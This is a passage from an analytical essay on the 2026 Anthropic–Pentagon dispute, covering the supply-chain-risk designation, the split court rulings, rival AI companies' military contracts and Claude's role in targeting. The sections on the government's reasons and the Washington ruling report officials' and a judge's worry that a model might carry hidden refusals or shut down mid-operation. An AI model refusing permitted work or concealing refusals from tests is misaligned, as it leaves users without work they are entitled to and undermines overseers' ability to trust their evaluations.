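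Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation as a supply chain risk reached the company on 4 March. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) called the move unprecedented. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the talks, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

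### The government's reasons

The strongest argument for the government is that elected leaders and the law, rather than military suppliers, should decide how a democracy fights. Joel Thayer makes a version of it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the product will do.

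An official told Axios that there was considerable grey area around both exceptions and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use separately (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to request an exception. A phone call would be useless if drones were attacking a ship and its crew had 30 seconds to respond.

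Evidence weakened other parts of the government's case. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government stopped relying on Michael's claim. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

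The remaining worry was that Anthropic, which trains each new version of Claude, could in theory build in refusals that the Pentagon's tests would miss. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. The concern is reasonable, but it applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of this kind, and said the difference was that it had lost trust in Anthropic.

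### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The court upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September (No. 26-1049).

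| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law that Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about foreign suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product and so deny its function |
| Was the government punishing Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
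| Result | Lin struck down the designation | The majority upheld the designation |

The different wording explains much of the disagreement. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the Washington majority, accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motive was irrelevant under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the military can't keep using old versions for ever. Katsas worried that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026)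 reports that, in the majority's view, the president and the defence secretary had to balance that risk against others.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read it as covering deliberate subversion and deceit, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

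Henderson's reading seems better suited to a law about supply chains. On the majority's reading, a company that sold the army trucks with a speed limiter disclosed in the contract might count as a risk because the limiter denies part of the truck's function. The majority could reply that a limit inside an AI model is harder to test than one on a truck. That is a reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but it doesn't make an open restriction sabotage.

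The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The Washington majority thought the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Lin found direct evidence of retaliation. The same restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling the company a risk, and Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation. The government also told Lin's court that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, accepting the clause would not have removed the supposed risk, so Anthropic's refusal can't fully explain the designation. Lin's account of the motive is therefore more convincing.

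On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The judges had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would probably agree to rehear it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive.

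### A customer's pressure and a state's compulsion

Much of what the Pentagon did to Anthropic is normal behaviour for a large customer. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Other measures were possible only because the customer was also the government.

| What the government did or threatened | Could a private customer do it? |
|---|---|
| Insist on "any lawful use" in its own contracts | Yes |
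| Move its work to other suppliers | Yes |
| Keep Claude out of systems that contractors build for it | Usually, by contract |
| Forbid contractors to do any business with Anthropic | Hardly ever |
| Declare the company a national security risk | No |
| Compel it to supply Claude without restrictions (a threat that Hegseth did not carry out) | No |

Cancelling the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years, while Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Even a $2 billion loss would be 10 times the agreement's maximum value. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

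Trump went further in June with a memorandum about AI that the armed forces depend on. It bars suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying such a model without the government's approval (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). A customer might reasonably ask for that, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a system during a battle. But a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault might now need permission to correct it.

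If the government had used the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic, the company's compliance would not have shown that profit had captured its mission. Compliance is harder to interpret when the government threatens a company's other sales, because the company can still refuse, and giving in would protect its income.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified military work within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The agreement allowed its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of the models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI also said it would run the models through its own cloud service, keep its safety systems in place and involve employees with security clearances.

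Critics objected that the contract tied these limits to existing law and Pentagon policy, so they added little to what the government already had to do. For example, the government can lawfully buy large amounts of data about Americans from commercial brokers. Sam Altman soon admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal and that it looked opportunistic. In early March the company added a ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The amendment addressed the objection about purchased data, but the word "intentional" could still allow surveillance that officials describe as a by-product of something else.

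Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a leaked memo that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". He had an interest in criticising a rival that had just taken his customer. Anthropic's written prohibitions were stricter, but OpenAI may have been better able to enforce its own, because the military's requests to the model still passed through OpenAI's safety systems.

The other two companies asked for less in public. In February xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses for classified work. Google reportedly did much the same in April, under a contract that said its AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations. If that report is right, Google had gone from promising not to build AI for weapons to stating an intention it could not enforce.

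By June the Pentagon was testing models from all three as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said in September that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Claude. He also said that troops preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, somewhat later than planned, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a BBC story.

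Anthropic's refusal therefore did not keep AI out of the uses it objected to. Like Hart and Zingales's clean company with a dirty rival, Anthropic could have justified accepting by arguing that the harm would happen anyway. It gave up little influence over those uses by leaving, because accepting would have removed its two prohibitions. But it did lose influence over everything else the military does with AI. The public argument may have helped get OpenAI's contract amended, although critics might have won that change without it.

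### Leaders, legal form and employees

Goldblatt, the legal scholar who thinks OpenAI used the public benefit corporation backwards, argues that the convictions of a company's leaders mattered more here than its legal form. The facts fit this fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. OpenAI has the firmer rule on paper, because its directors must ignore profit when they decide on safety and security, but it accepted the Pentagon's clause. Amodei handled Anthropic's side of the dispute, and there is no public sign that its Trust took part.

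Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that OpenAI now resembles Novo Nordisk, whose business earns money that a foundation spends on good causes. OpenAI's leaders can therefore present a Pentagon contract as income for the OpenAI Foundation, which has initially committed $25 billion to health, disease research and resilience to AI. Anthropic exists mainly to develop AI safely, so its leaders can't easily justify a controversial contract by what a charity will do with the proceeds.

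This explanation is plausible, but Eldar and Ørberg offer no evidence that anybody at OpenAI reasoned this way. The contrast between the companies has also narrowed since Eldar and Ørberg wrote in April, because Anthropic now has its own public-benefit fund, which holds its shares. If their theory is right, Anthropic should become more willing to accept such contracts.

Goldblatt's claim is hard to test too, because conviction and legal form are connected. People who care about safety are more likely to set up a company that protects it, and Amodei could refuse more easily because no outside shareholder could dismiss him. OpenAI was also in a different position, because it negotiated after seeing what happened to Anthropic, when refusing looked more dangerous and the contract was available.

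Google's history suggests that employees also matter. In 2018 it had neither a mission-led legal form nor leaders who opposed military work on principle, but it gave up Project Maven because its staff objected. In 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They filed it in a personal capacity, and their employers kept working with the Pentagon. Perhaps these employees had less power than Google's staff had in 2018, or used less of it, since a legal brief puts much less pressure on an employer than a threat to leave.

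Conviction is probably the best single explanation for Anthropic's refusal, but one refusal by one company is weak evidence. The evidence for Goldblatt's view would be much stronger if Anthropic accepted the clause under a new chief executive while its legal structure stayed the same.

### The military uses that Anthropic accepted

The case for capture rests on what Anthropic had agreed to before the dispute. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, but the military kept using it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March that it would take more than a month to begin replacing the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

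The software company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project Google had left and reportedly included Claude. McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites a Washington Post report that Maven was suggesting targets and ranking them by priority. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the Iran war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in that strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

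No one has shown that any of this broke Anthropic's terms. Scientific American explains that Claude summarises information for the Pentagon but cannot "pull a trigger". But human approval can mean very little when there is no time for it. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams shared the work, each would have about 29 minutes per target, minus time for rest and other duties. Officers may have checked many of the targets before the war, leaving more time for the others.

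Anthropic argued against autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude makes mistakes and the consequences could be grave. The same argument applies, though less strongly, when Claude helps to rank targets for an officer who has half an hour to check them. Anthropic refused the first use but accepted the second, a position under which it could keep most of its military business.

Anthropic changed its public account of safety to some extent to fit its national security business. It relaxed its terms for those customers and then offered to drop every restriction but two. In his statement refusing the Pentagon's demand, Amodei stressed that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. In effect, the company came to define the safe military use of Claude as any lawful use outside those two exceptions. However, both exceptions predate the dispute, so Anthropic did not invent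 them to look principled. It also kept them after they became expensive, whereas Google dropped its promise about weapons.

Refusing may also have attracted customers and recruits who admired the decision, as the politics of Ben & Jerry's attracted customers to its ice cream. But Anthropic could not count on that when Hegseth was threatening much of its other business.

### Which goal gave way in the dispute

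Anthropic's mission required it to keep Claude away from uses that it considered unreliable or that the law did not adequately control. Its business required it to satisfy a customer that could damage its sales to others. Amodei and his colleagues first put profit ahead of safety by dropping most of the restrictions, then kept the last two at the expense of profit.

Anthropic lost its Pentagon work and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. Its business still recovered, helped by Lin's injunction, and it sold shares to the public nine months after the refusal. The safety goal has not recovered in military work, where the Pentagon now relies on suppliers that accepted looser terms. The Washington ruling also makes it riskier for those suppliers to refuse later demands.

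Anthropic's compromise broke down when the Pentagon stopped accepting it. OpenAI also compromised, but gave the Pentagon more. Google comes closest to capture, because it gave up its promise about weapons before anyone forced it to.

Anthropic and the Pentagon may negotiate again, especially if the full court rehears the case. If Anthropic then gives up the exception for autonomous weapons, it should be able to show that Claude has become reliable enough. Greater reliability would not justify giving up the exception for surveillance, because that would require a change in the law.
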